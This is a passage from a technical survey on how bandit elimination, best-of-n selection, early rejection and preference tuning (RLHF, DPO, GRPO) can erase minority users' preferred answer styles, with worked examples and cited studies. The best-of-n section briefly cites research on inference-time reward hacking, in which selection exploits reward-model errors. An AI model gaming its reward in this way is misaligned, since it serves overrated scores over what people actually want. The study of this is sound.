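- Proportional: users arrive at random, and the team sees each user's group before choosing a version.
- Agnostic: the team chooses a version first and learns the user's group afterwards.
- Oblivious: the team never learns the group.

Each method in this list needs at least as many ratings as the one before it, but the differences can be small. In 3,000 simulated tests, the active method needed 14,871 ratings on average, the proportional method 15,231 and the agnostic method 15,444. Giving every version the same number of trials took 21,586, so adapting the trials to the results reduced the number of ratings more than controlling who took part did.

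Whether recruiting users by group is worthwhile depends largely on how much weight the team gives each group. In a simple test of two versions with equally noisy ratings, the formulas in the paper show that active recruitment doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed if the team weights the groups by size. If the team gives the majority and the minority equal weight, recruitment cuts that number roughly in half, because ordinary traffic provides too few minority users for equal weighting.

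Russac and colleagues also replayed data from a real test of two new versions of some page text against the existing one. The differences were so small that the data, about 14 million observations, ran out before an equal split of trials reached an answer, with the estimated risk of error still at 67%. Every version of the paper's own adaptive algorithm brought that risk below the 10% target, and a simpler adaptive rule narrowly missed it. However, the "groups" were six-hour periods of the day, so the test shows how to handle changing traffic rather than differences in taste.

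Such a test helps M mainly by producing a separate average for each group. Weighting those averages by population share would still rank M last, but if the team puts all the weight on the minority, M beats P by 0.50. The team can do this with the same data, provided there are enough minority ratings.

### Choosing whom to ask next

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, calculate how many ratings to take from each group when the goal is to recommend the best option to every group. In the worst case, the expected loss from a group's recommendation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ratings from that group. If group j makes up a share p(j) of users and supplies a share q(j) of the ratings, the loss over all users is proportional to

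Σ p(j) / √q(j).

This is smallest when q(j) is proportional to p(j) to the power 2/3. Small groups then get more than their population share of the ratings, because early ratings improve a recommendation more than later ones do. In the example, 24% of the ratings come from the minority instead of 15%.

The team can reach this share without recruiting everyone by group. If about 10% of the ratings come from recruited minority users and the rest from ordinary traffic, the minority supplies 24% of all ratings. When the team doesn't know the groups' sizes, it can first estimate them from ordinary traffic. The algorithm keeps collecting ratings from ordinary traffic until the remaining ratings are just enough to reach the best division, and then recruits by group.

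Shahverdikondori and colleagues tested this on film ratings from MovieLens, with five films and 14 groups defined by gender and age. With a UCB rule within each group in both cases, the average loss after 10,000 ratings was 42% lower than with ordinary traffic, but after 2,500 ratings it was no lower.

With only two groups, the theoretical gain is small. Raising the minority's share of the ratings from 15% to 24% lowers the loss over all users by about 2%, while taking half the ratings from the minority would raise the loss by 8%. The gain is small because the formula weights each group's loss by its size, so mistakes about the minority add little to the total. If the team weights the groups equally, the best split under the same formula is an equal one.

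For several splits, the table shows how many ratings the service in the example needs to establish that M beats Q among minority users, using the fixed 95% radius.

| Minority share of ratings | Ratings per style | Total for three styles | Ratings from recruited minority users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (ordinary traffic) | 247 | 741 | 0 |
| 24% | 155 | 465 | 49 |
| 50% | 74 | 222 | 91 |
| 100% | 37 | 111 | 111 |

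Every row includes 111 minority ratings, or 37 for each style. Oversampling reduces the number of majority ratings, which do not help answer this question. With the wider radius for repeated checks, an equal split reduces the requirement from about 2,290 ratings per style to about 690.

A team that oversamples has to correct its overall averages by averaging each group separately and weighting the results by the groups' true shares. With half the ratings from each group, the uncorrected averages are 0.55 for P, 0.525 for Q and 0.65 for M. A dashboard that used these would rank M first, and the service might give everyone a style that 85% of users dislike. The corrected average is less precise, so comparing P with M over all users takes about 50% more ratings than it would with ordinary traffic.

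An equal split also slows the choice of the majority's style. P beats Q by only 0.10 among majority users, and establishing that takes 738 majority ratings per style. Collecting them takes 868 total ratings per style with ordinary traffic and 1,476 with an equal split. It would therefore be sensible to oversample the minority before the first cut and return to ordinary traffic once M is safe.

### Dropping only styles that lose in every group

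Keeping the whole Pareto set is the most cautious of the four criteria, but it can take many ratings. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2024), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, introduced the first algorithms for finding this set with a fixed number of trials. Their method, Empirical Gap Elimination, works as follows:

1. Test every remaining arm equally often.
2. Use the averages so far to estimate which arms belong to the Pareto set.
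3. For each arm, calculate its gap, which measures how far the averages would have to move to change that classification.
4. Stop testing the arms with the largest gaps, and record each as "keep" or "drop".
5. Repeat until at most one arm remains, and keep that one too.

One version removes a single arm in each round, and another removes half of them, as sequential halving does. In both, an arm can leave the trial because it has already been accepted. With the true approval rates, the gap is 0.20 for M and 0.05 for P and Q, so M would be labeled "keep" and leave first. The rest of the budget would go to P and Q, which are harder to separate because Q's advantage among minority users is only 0.05.

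The probability of any mistake falls exponentially as the budget grows, but the guarantee is loose. For P, Q and M, the bound for the version that removes one arm at a time falls to 5% only after about 264,000 trials. The theory also assumes that each trial returns a result for every objective. If the objectives are the approval rates of different groups, each trial needs a rating from every group, and only about one in seven users in ordinary traffic belongs to the minority.

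This caution means that ruling out a poor style takes more ratings. Suppose the pool also contains a style, R, that 50% of majority users and 35% of minority users approve of. Its average is 0.4775, almost the same as M's 0.475, so a rule based on averages cannot distinguish R, which neither group likes best, from M, which the minority loves. The Pareto rule can, because Q's approval rate is 0.10 higher than R's in both groups. But confirming this with the fixed radius takes 738 ratings per style from each group, which requires 4,920 ratings per style from ordinary traffic, or 1,476 with an equal split. The pooled average would rule out R after about 235 ratings per style.

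Protecting M takes far fewer ratings than removing R. After 37 minority ratings per style, the service has enough evidence that neither P nor Q beats M in every group. A team that can't collect many ratings could therefore protect any style that clearly leads in some group, and use a less demanding rule to choose among the rest.

In *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply Pareto set identification to prompts for language models. They tested sets of up to 100 prompts for summarizing news articles and scored the summaries on brevity and on overlap with a reference summary. With an average of eight to ten trials per prompt, the prompts selected by elimination covered about 90% of the best possible trade-off, compared with the low to mid 80s for those selected by testing every prompt equally often.

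In one set of results with 100 prompts and only three trials per prompt, plain elimination did no better than equal testing. A version that used a small neural network to predict a prompt's scores from its text did better, because trials of one prompt also improved the network's predictions for similar prompts. This could reduce the number of ratings needed when many styles resemble each other, but the network might have few similar examples to learn from when a minority style is distinctive.

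Brevity is an aspect of style, so the selected prompts can include some that produce short summaries and others that produce fuller ones. But the experiment used automatic scores, which are easy to collect and cover every objective each time. No one rated the summaries, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when each objective is the approval of a different group of people.

### The burden on minority raters

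If the minority supplies half the ratings, each minority user has to rate 5.7 times as often as each majority user, and some of the styles in the trial are bad. Whether this is unfair depends partly on what minority users would otherwise get. In the trial with 222 ratings, the minority's 111 answers would earn about 65 approvals, compared with about 44 if they all used P. The majority's 111 answers would earn about 15 fewer approvals than they would under P.

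Minority users therefore benefit even during this trial, but only because one of the three styles happens to suit them. If the pool held ten styles that they dislike, they would do most of the rating and get little benefit. Asking the same few people repeatedly is also less informative than asking new people, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. A service can limit both problems by paying raters, capping requests per person, and ending the oversampling once it has enough evidence.

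### When membership is unknown

Most of these rules require the service to know who belongs to the minority, but it may have only a guess based on past behaviour. Suppose it flags some users as likely minority members, and 60% of them are. Among flagged users, M's approval rate is 0.70 and P's is 0.52. The gap is 0.18 instead of 0.50, so the service needs 228 flagged ratings per style instead of 37. If fewer than 37.5% of the flagged users belong to the minority, P has the higher approval rate among them, and more ratings will only strengthen the wrong conclusion that the minority prefers P.

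A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down from each user cannot reveal the groups, because ratings of style M would have the same distribution if every user approved of 47.5% of its answers. Multiple ratings from each user provide some evidence. If each user rates two answers in style M, about 26% will approve of both, compared with 23% if everyone had the same approval rate. Detecting such a small difference takes hundreds of users.

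Asking people about their preferences is more direct than inferring their group, and may be less intrusive. It can happen after they rate an answer, as in the agnostic method. Russac and colleagues warn that a company could use group information to exploit people's personal characteristics, and suggest that it may sometimes have to give up using that information altogether.

### Many overlapping groups

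The sampling methods above put each user in exactly one group, but people belong to many. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations. A team would need about 105 ratings of each style from every combination, or more than 107,000 per style in total, to find a favourite as distinctive as M in every combination while keeping the overall chance of error near 5%.

The team could instead examine the traits one at a time. Each rating would count towards ten groups, and if every trait divided users in half, about 134 ratings per style would be enough for all 20 groups. This is feasible, but it can miss a taste that depends on a combination of traits. Suppose the people who like M are the one in eight users with three particular traits. For each of these traits, only a quarter of the users who have it like M, so M's approval rate in that group is 0.525 and P's is 0.625. P would be the favourite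 in all 20 groups, and the team would find no reason to keep M.

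## Best-of-n selection and stopping responses before they finish

Best-of-n sampling sends the user only the highest-scoring response, so it can drop a style within a single request, before any user sees it, whereas elimination rules drop a style after users have rated it. With best-of-n sampling, a style can therefore be common among the candidates but nearly absent from what users receive.

### How best-of-n changes a style's share

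Suppose the service's model writes only in styles P and M, and each response is in style M with probability q = 0.3. Without selection, 30% of the answers users receive are in M.

The worst case for M is a reward model that always scores it below P. The service then returns M only if all n responses are in M, which happens with probability qⁿ. With n = 4, this is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

In practice the scores overlap, and a good answer in M can beat a mediocre one in P. A simple model gives each response its style's average score plus random noise, with M's average lower by an offset d. The calculation is easy if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose upper tail thins out exponentially. The highest of k Gumbel scores follows the same curve, shifted up by ln k. If k of the n responses are in M, the chance that one of them wins is

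k e^(−d) / (k e^(−d) + n − k).

As n grows, k/n approaches q, and M's share of the returned answers approaches

q e^(−d) / (q e^(−d) + 1 − q).

For q = 0.3 and d = 1, this is 13.6%. Each response in M has 0.37 times the weight of a response in P, however many responses there are to choose from.

M has no such floor when the noise is normally distributed. The table compares the three cases, using a standard deviation of about 1.28 for both kinds of noise.

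| Responses per prompt | M always scores lower | Gumbel noise, d = 1 | Normal noise, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 16% | 15% |
| 16 | almost 0% | 14% | 9% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 14% | 6% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 14% | 3% |

The offset here is 0.78 standard deviations, similar to the penalty that some reward models gave machine-translated African American Language. The type of noise hardly matters at n = 4 but matters a good deal at n = 64. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, put practical values of n at 4 to 128, so both cases can arise.

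If a user's approval depends only on style, going from one response to 16 with normal noise lowers minority approval from 55% to 44%. Majority approval rises from 61% to 67%, and the average over all users rises from 60% to 64%.

### Why the tails of the score distribution matter

When n is large, the winner has one of the very highest scores, so M's share depends on how many of those scores belong to M. With Gumbel noise, an offset of 1 reduces the number of M scores above a high level by the same factor whatever the level. With normal noise, the factor grows with the level. In the example, a response in P is about 3 times as likely as one in M to score one standard deviation above P's average, and about 14 times as likely to score three standard deviations above it.

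In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse the same kind of competition between correct and incorrect answers. They show that if both sets of scores are normally distributed, the set with the wider spread eventually wins almost every time, even if its average is lower. If the spreads are equal, the set with the higher average wins. The mathematics works for any two classes of response, although they did not apply it to styles.

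M could therefore take over if its scores were more spread out than P's. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover at

n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose M's average is 1 point lower than P's and P's standard deviation is 1. If M's standard deviation is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 responses. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7, although the approximation is rough for so few responses.

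To study real scores, Yano and colleagues used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or coding problem, and scored the responses with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a wider spread, and in some settings accuracy rose with n and then fell. Reward models might also score an unfamiliar style less consistently, which would help M survive. But the winning M answers would tend to be those the reward model overrated most, and minority users might not like them.

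According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), if the errors in the scores have very heavy tails, extra samples eventually do harm, and the expected quality of the winner falls back towards that of an unselected response. This is because extreme scores are then mostly errors. If these errors are equally common in both styles, M's share should drift back towards 30%, but only because selection no longer favours better responses.

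*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to the tail of the scores for each prompt. When top scores are rare, the rule is close to best-of-n. When many responses score near the maximum, the reward model's errors are more likely to determine which one wins, so the rule spreads selection over more of them. The method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests. It was not designed to protect styles, and it would give M little protection where top scores are rare.

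### Whose wins best-of-n counts

Sriraman and Block (2026) give the strongest theoretical defence of best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Earlier work judged the method by its expected reward and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead judge it by its win rate, or how often the returned response beats an ordinary one from the same model. They prove that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee available to any method that can only sample and score responses.

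Their bound on the shortfall from a better model has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain the kind of answer that the better model would give. The other grows roughly as

n × ε × ln(1/ε),

where ε is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the true reward. A larger n gives the reward model more opportunities to pick a response that it overrates.

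The theorem assumes one true reward that ranks every response, so it doesn't account for users who would rank them differently. If the true reward is average approval, replacing an answer in M with one in P counts as an improvement, even when the reader belongs to the minority.

A team could instead apply the theorem with a minority user's own ranking as the true reward. Suppose the reward model always ranks P above M and the minority user always does the reverse. They disagree on every pair that contains one response in each style, which is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42% of all pairs. Ignoring constant factors, the second part of the bound exceeds 1 with only three responses, so it gives this user no guarantee. The theorem supports best-of-n for people whose tastes the reward model represents.

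Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under standard assumptions, as n grows the expected true reward must rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the example, majority approval rises steadily and minority approval falls steadily, so the best n is 1 for the minority and as large as the service can run for the majority.

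### Stopping weak responses early

Generating hundreds of complete responses to each prompt is expensive. Sun and colleagues' method, Speculative Rejection, reduces the cost by abandoning responses that start badly:

1. Start many more responses than the GPU has memory to finish, possibly thousands.
2. Generate them in parallel until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score each unfinished response with the reward model.
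4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α, which frees memory.
5. Continue the others, and repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever the memory fills up again.
6. Return the completed response with the highest score.

With α = 0.5, this resembles sequential halving, except that each arm is a single response and the evidence is a score for its opening. The system has no measure of how good a stopped response would have been.

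The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 responses to a prompt asking how to steal money from someone's bank account. They scored each response after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and again at the end. A response that began by refusing scored 2.92 at the first check and 8.19 at the end. One that began by explaining how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at the first check would have kept the response with the highest final score and saved about 85.5% of the tokens, but this cut-off could not have been known in advance.

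They also compared partial and final scores on 100 randomly chosen prompts and found a positive correlation. But the bank example is an easy case, because a refusal is often obvious from the first sentence.

With Llama-3-8B as the generator, the method reached a score on one GPU that plain best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and α = 0.5, its answers beat those from best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons, averaged over three models, while answers from best-of-3,840 beat them in 63%. The instruction-tuned Llama model gained less because its answers were shorter, which left time for fewer cuts.

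These results are from 2024, and nobody recorded the styles of the responses the method stopped. Even with perfect early scores, the method would return what best-of-n returns with a very large n. In the normal-noise example, M's share would then be 3% or less.

### What the error bound assumes

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mathematical reasoning. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. The system scores the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a step, drops the weakest candidates, completes the rest, and branches each of those into several continuations.

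They bound the chance of dropping the candidate that would have finished best by

(n − 1) × exp(−Δ² / 4σ²).

Here Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between that candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. With 64 candidates, the bound falls to 5% only if the gap is 5.3 times the noise. If the gap is twice the noise, the bound is about 23, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The length of the opening does not appear in the formula, so a longer opening lowers the bound only if it widens the gap or reduces the noise.

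The proof also assumes that expected partial scores rank the candidates in the same order as expected final scores. A style that starts poorly and finishes well breaks this assumption, so the bound no longer applies.

Cheshmi and colleagues also give a simple model of how well an early score predicts the final score. If every token adds an independent, similar amount to the score, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is √(τ/L). A correlation of 0.8 therefore requires 64% of the text. In their experiments, which scored the openings of single reasoning steps, the correlation exceeded 0.78 after 32 tokens and 0.9 after 64. For a 400-token chat answer, however, the formula would give a correlation of only 0.4 after 64 tokens.

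Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without reducing accuracy, but their detailed results vary. On SAT mathematics questions with four candidates, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 30.8% when the system scored candidates on their first 32 tokens. With 64 candidates and 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 56.8%. Both tests used the same reward model. They suggest that Qwen gained more because it writes long, exploratory solutions, many of which the system can safely abandon.

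### Styles that reach the point late

Early scoring might especially disadvantage styles that put the conclusion last. An answer might tell a story, acknowledge the reader's feelings, or set out several views before giving its advice. A reward model's score for the opening alone would not reflect that advice.

Suppose complete answers in P and M have the same distribution of scores, so plain best-of-n would leave M's share at 30%. But at the first check, M's scores are one standard deviation lower because its answers haven't reached the point yet. If the system stops the lower half of the pool, 61% of P answers survive but only 24% of M answers do, and M's share falls to 14%. M's share of the winning answers would fall less if the best M answers also had better openings.

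Stopping responses early in best-of-n selection may remove minority response styles, but this is an inference, as no published study appears to have tested it. The closest support comes from Cheshmi and colleagues, who warn that early rejection may drop the best candidate when its value appears late, and give creative writing as one example. Reward models also usually train on complete responses, so unfinished ones are unfamiliar input.

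There are also reasons to doubt that early rejection disadvantages minority styles. Qwen's exploratory solutions did better with early rejection than without it, although they competed only with other solutions by the same model. A warm opening might score well before the answer has given any advice. If M is a blunt or brief style, early scoring could favour it, because Speculative Rejection may compare a finished short answer with the openings of longer ones.

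A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers would write two versions of each answer with the same content, tone and length, one with the conclusion first and the other with it last. They would keep the pairs whose complete versions get nearly equal scores, then score the openings at 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens and apply the same cutoff to both versions. If the claim is right, conclusion-last answers will survive less often at short lengths, and the difference will disappear as the opening approaches the full answer. With about 390 answers of each kind, four out of five such experiments would detect a difference between survival rates of 40% and 50%. Ratings from users who prefer the conclusion-last version would show whether they valued the answers that were stopped.

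### Finishing every response but generating fewer

Some later methods save computation without judging unfinished text. The method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) generates complete responses one at a time and stops when another is unlikely to improve the best score by enough to justify the extra computation. It matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses.

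Generating responses one after another is slow, so Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches. The system generates a second batch only if the likely improvement justifies the extra computation and waiting time. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, so it is less likely to continue when the server is busy. In simulations, the method reached the same reward as best-of-n with less computation and waiting time combined.

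These methods don't penalize a style for reaching the point late, because the reward model scores only complete answers. But they use a single definition of a good score, so if the first few responses include an excellent one in P, the system stops sampling, even if it has not yet produced anything in M.

### Selecting less aggressively

The simplest remedy is a smaller n. In the normal-noise example, reducing n from 64 to 4 raises M's share from 6% to 15% and saves computation. But it also lowers the average score, including among answers in P.

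The reward-model score keeps rising with n, so it cannot be used to decide where to stop increasing n. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each n on a separate outcome, such as accuracy or user feedback. The method needs only one logged outcome per prompt and some new samples from the model. One version chooses the n with the largest improvement that the data support with high confidence, and stays at n = 1 if the data support no improvement. A team could run this version separately for each user group. In the example, it would keep n = 1 for the minority. With few minority ratings, however, it might also keep n = 1 for a minority that would benefit from selection.

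Soft best-of-n makes the choice partly random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as generating n responses and returning response i with probability

e^(r(i)/λ) / Σ e^(r(j)/λ),

where r(i) is the score of response i and the sum runs over all n responses. The temperature λ controls the randomness. Near zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at very high values it picks any of the n responses with equal probability.

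As n grows, the distribution of returned answers approaches a fixed limit, and the paper proves that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the noise is the same for both styles, M's share in that limit is

q e^(−d/λ) / (q e^(−d/λ) + 1 − q).

With λ = 1, this is the same as the Gumbel formula, so M keeps 13.6% even when the noise is normal. M keeps 20.6% with λ = 2 and 5.5% with λ = 0.5. Soft selection thus guarantees M a minimum that ordinary best-of-n does not.

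But this protection comes mainly from selecting less strongly. In the normal-noise example, soft selection from a large pool with λ = 1 gives about the same average score as ordinary best-of-7, which leaves M with 12%. A team concerned only with M's share would gain little from soft selection compared with using a smaller n.

Sriraman and Block propose choosing a response at random from a fixed top fraction of the pool. If the service chooses from the top sixteenth, M's share settles at about 7% as the pool grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it keeps falling. They designed this rule to prevent a large pool from magnifying errors in the reward model, and the limit on M's decline is a side effect.

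Soft selection can also use a small model to write the candidates for a large one. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) describes a method that does this, which reduced waiting time by up to 28% on reasoning benchmarks. To correct for the difference between the two models, the method gives extra weight to responses that the large model is more likely to write than the small one. If the large model writes a particular M answer ten times as often, that answer gets ten times the weight. The correction cannot help if the small model's candidates include no M answers. If only 3% of its responses are in M, a pool of four includes at least one 11% of the time.

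### Changing the scorer or keeping one response per style

All these rules still rank M below P. A service that knows the user belongs to the minority could instead score the same pool with a reward model for that group. If that model always ranks M first, the service returns M whenever the pool contains it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.3 and n = 4, this is 76%, and minority approval rises to 78%, compared with 55% without selection.

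This requires a second scorer but no extra responses. That scorer is hard to make accurate, since reward models trained on a small group's comparisons still often mispredict the group's choices. Early rejection also has to use the group's scorer from the first cut, because otherwise the general scorer may stop every response in M before the group's scorer is applied.

When the service doesn't know the user's group, it can sort the responses by style and keep the highest-scoring one in each. M then survives with the same probability, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, without having to outscore P. Generating more responses now helps M: eight raise its chance of survival from 76% to 94%. Rare styles need many more responses. If each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, roughly the rate estimated earlier, it takes 74 responses to have a 95% chance of including one.

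The sorting has to group answers by style rather than meaning. It also leaves several answers, so the service still needs a way to choose among them for each user.

A team could combine this with Speculative Rejection by stopping the lowest-scoring half of the responses within each style instead of overall. M would then keep its share of the pool at every cut, even if its openings scored badly. The system would need to recognize each response's style from its opening, which may be hard if the style is defined by how an answer ends. The team could avoid this problem by asking the model for particular styles and labelling each response by its request. Nobody appears to have compared these variants with ordinary best-of-n by counting which styles survive.

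## Training a model on the responses that survive

A team can reverse most cuts by lowering n, loosening a threshold or putting a style back into a trial, because the model that writes the candidates stays the same. Training on the surviving responses changes that model. If it learns to imitate them perfectly in supervised fine-tuning, for example, it will write each style as often as that style appears in the training data.

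Suppose a model writes in style M 30% of the time, and the team trains it on the best of 16 responses to each prompt. In the normal-noise example, only 9% of those best responses are in M, so the new model writes in M 9% of the time even without selection. The chance that a pool of four responses includes at least one in M falls from 76% to 31%. This weakens every remedy that chooses from the pool, such as keeping the best response in each style. The team can return to the old model if it kept a copy, but would lose whatever else the training improved.

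### How preference tuning magnifies a majority

Imitation preserves the survivors' proportions, but RLHF and DPO can make a model give a minority response far less often than its share of the votes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out how much less often in the simplest case, with two possible responses, y and y′, and a share p of raters who prefer y.

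1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model fits the raters' comparisons exactly when r(y) − r(y′) = ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. RLHF then looks for the model π with the highest average reward minus β × KL(π‖π_ref). Here π_ref is the model before tuning, the KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from it, and β sets the price of moving.
3. The solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).
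4. Substituting the rewards from step 1 gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), with 1 − p in place of p for y′.

The odds between the two responses are therefore

π(y)/π(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

DPO has the same solution. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of raters prefer y and β is 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. With the same β, even if 45% of raters prefer y′ and the original model was equally likely to write either response, the tuned model writes y′ only 12% of the time.

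The reward model in this derivation accurately records the 80/20 split. The distortion comes from the next step, which treats the reward as a quantity to maximize. The loss occurs because β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty itself, but without any penalty the best model would always write y.

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training does not reach. It also assumes that the prompt does not reveal who is asking. If a user writes "be blunt", p is the share of raters who prefer a blunt answer to that request, and the same amplification then favours bluntness.

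### Paying separately for variety

A team could raise β to keep more variety, but this would also tie the model more closely to the original, so it would learn less from the ratings. The KL penalty has these two effects because it combines two quantities:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), is high when the new model writes things that the original would rarely write. The entropy, H(π), is high when the new model spreads its probability over many responses. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each its own weight and maximizes

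average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref).

For two responses, the solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. Setting α to 1 makes the odds proportional to the votes, apart from a reduced influence of the original model. The table shows how often the tuned model writes the minority response when β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write either response.

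| Raters who prefer the minority response | α = 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 12% | 27% | 45% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 12% | 40% |
| 30% | 0.02% | 1.4% | 30% |
| 15% | 0.000003% | 0.02% | 15% |

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning by tuning a small Mistral model on a public set of human comparisons. They measured three kinds of quality and three kinds of variety, and compared the results with those from raising the temperature of a DPO model, the usual way to get varied answers. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety in all nine combinations. Raising the temperature also produced strings of nonsense, while Soft Preference Learning kept the text more coherent because it changes the probabilities of whole responses instead of single words.

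Variety also helped on hard mathematics problems, where a model gets many attempts and needs only one success. With 128 attempts at the hardest grade-school problems in the test, the new method solved 58%, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a higher temperature. On medium problems, DPO did better, solving 85% compared with 81%. The gains come from a wider search for one right answer, and they are not evidence that a minority of users would get answers they like.

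The method worked best with α well below 1, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the ratings is one reason. Raters disagreed in 37% of the comparisons they used, and much of this was probably random error. If 20% of raters choose a bad answer by mistake, a model with α = 1 will give that answer 20% of the time, while ordinary tuning will almost eliminate it. Magnifying the majority therefore helps if the minority is mistaken, but it does harm if the minority has different tastes, and p alone can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

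Proportional output would not serve minority users well by itself either. If the service in the running example used P for 85% of answers and M for 15%, at random, minority approval would rise from 40% to 47.5%, and average approval would fall from 65.5% to 62.8%. The main benefit is that the model would still write M fairly often. A pool of four answers would include an M answer 48% of the time, and a scorer for the minority could then select it.

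### When the comparison group is the wrong one

Another popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can weaken a minority's feedback in a different way. The model writes a batch of responses to a prompt and receives a reward for each. GRPO subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. This gives each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. The "group" in the name is the batch of responses, not a group of users.

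Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose a batch contains seven answers in P and one in M, and the reward is average approval, 0.655 for P and 0.475 for M. M's advantage is −2.65 and each P answer's is +0.38. If M's reward were 0.654, the advantages would be the same, so a difference of 0.001 in average approval would push the model away from M as hard as a difference of 0.18.

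Mixing rewards from different user groups in one batch also distorts training. Suppose everyone has been getting P, so the pooled average reward is 0.655, and the model then tries M on a minority user. M's expected reward is 0.90, which is 0.245 above the pooled average. But minority users give P only 0.40, so M is an improvement of 0.50 for them, about twice what the comparison with the pooled average shows. Minority users also prefer Q to P, giving it 0.45, but training discourages Q because its reward is 0.205 below the pooled average.

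P-GRPO, a personalized version of GRPO from 2026, compares each reward with past rewards from the same preference group. In the example, the advantages for minority users before scaling would be 0.50 for M and 0.05 for Q. The method requires knowing each user's group and, like MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models, having enough feedback from that group. The model also needs some information about who is asking. If prompts from different groups look identical, the majority's more numerous ratings will still push the model towards P.

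### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured the loss at each stage of training in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. The researchers compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model, which had learned only to continue text. They belong to three lineages:

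- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples by two other language models, then applied DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models answer directly. They started from the fine-tuned Think model, and their developers fine-tuned it again on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources before applying DPO and reinforcement learning.
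- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and code to stories and questions about values. The main measure is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of answers, which is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. The table shows how much each stage changed this measure, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

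| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

On prompts from PRISM, both the Think and the Instruct lineages lost 78% of their variety. The base model's 16 answers to a PRISM prompt amounted to about 4.6 distinct ones, while the final models' answers amounted to about 1.6. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 75 points of the loss in Think and 65 in Instruct.

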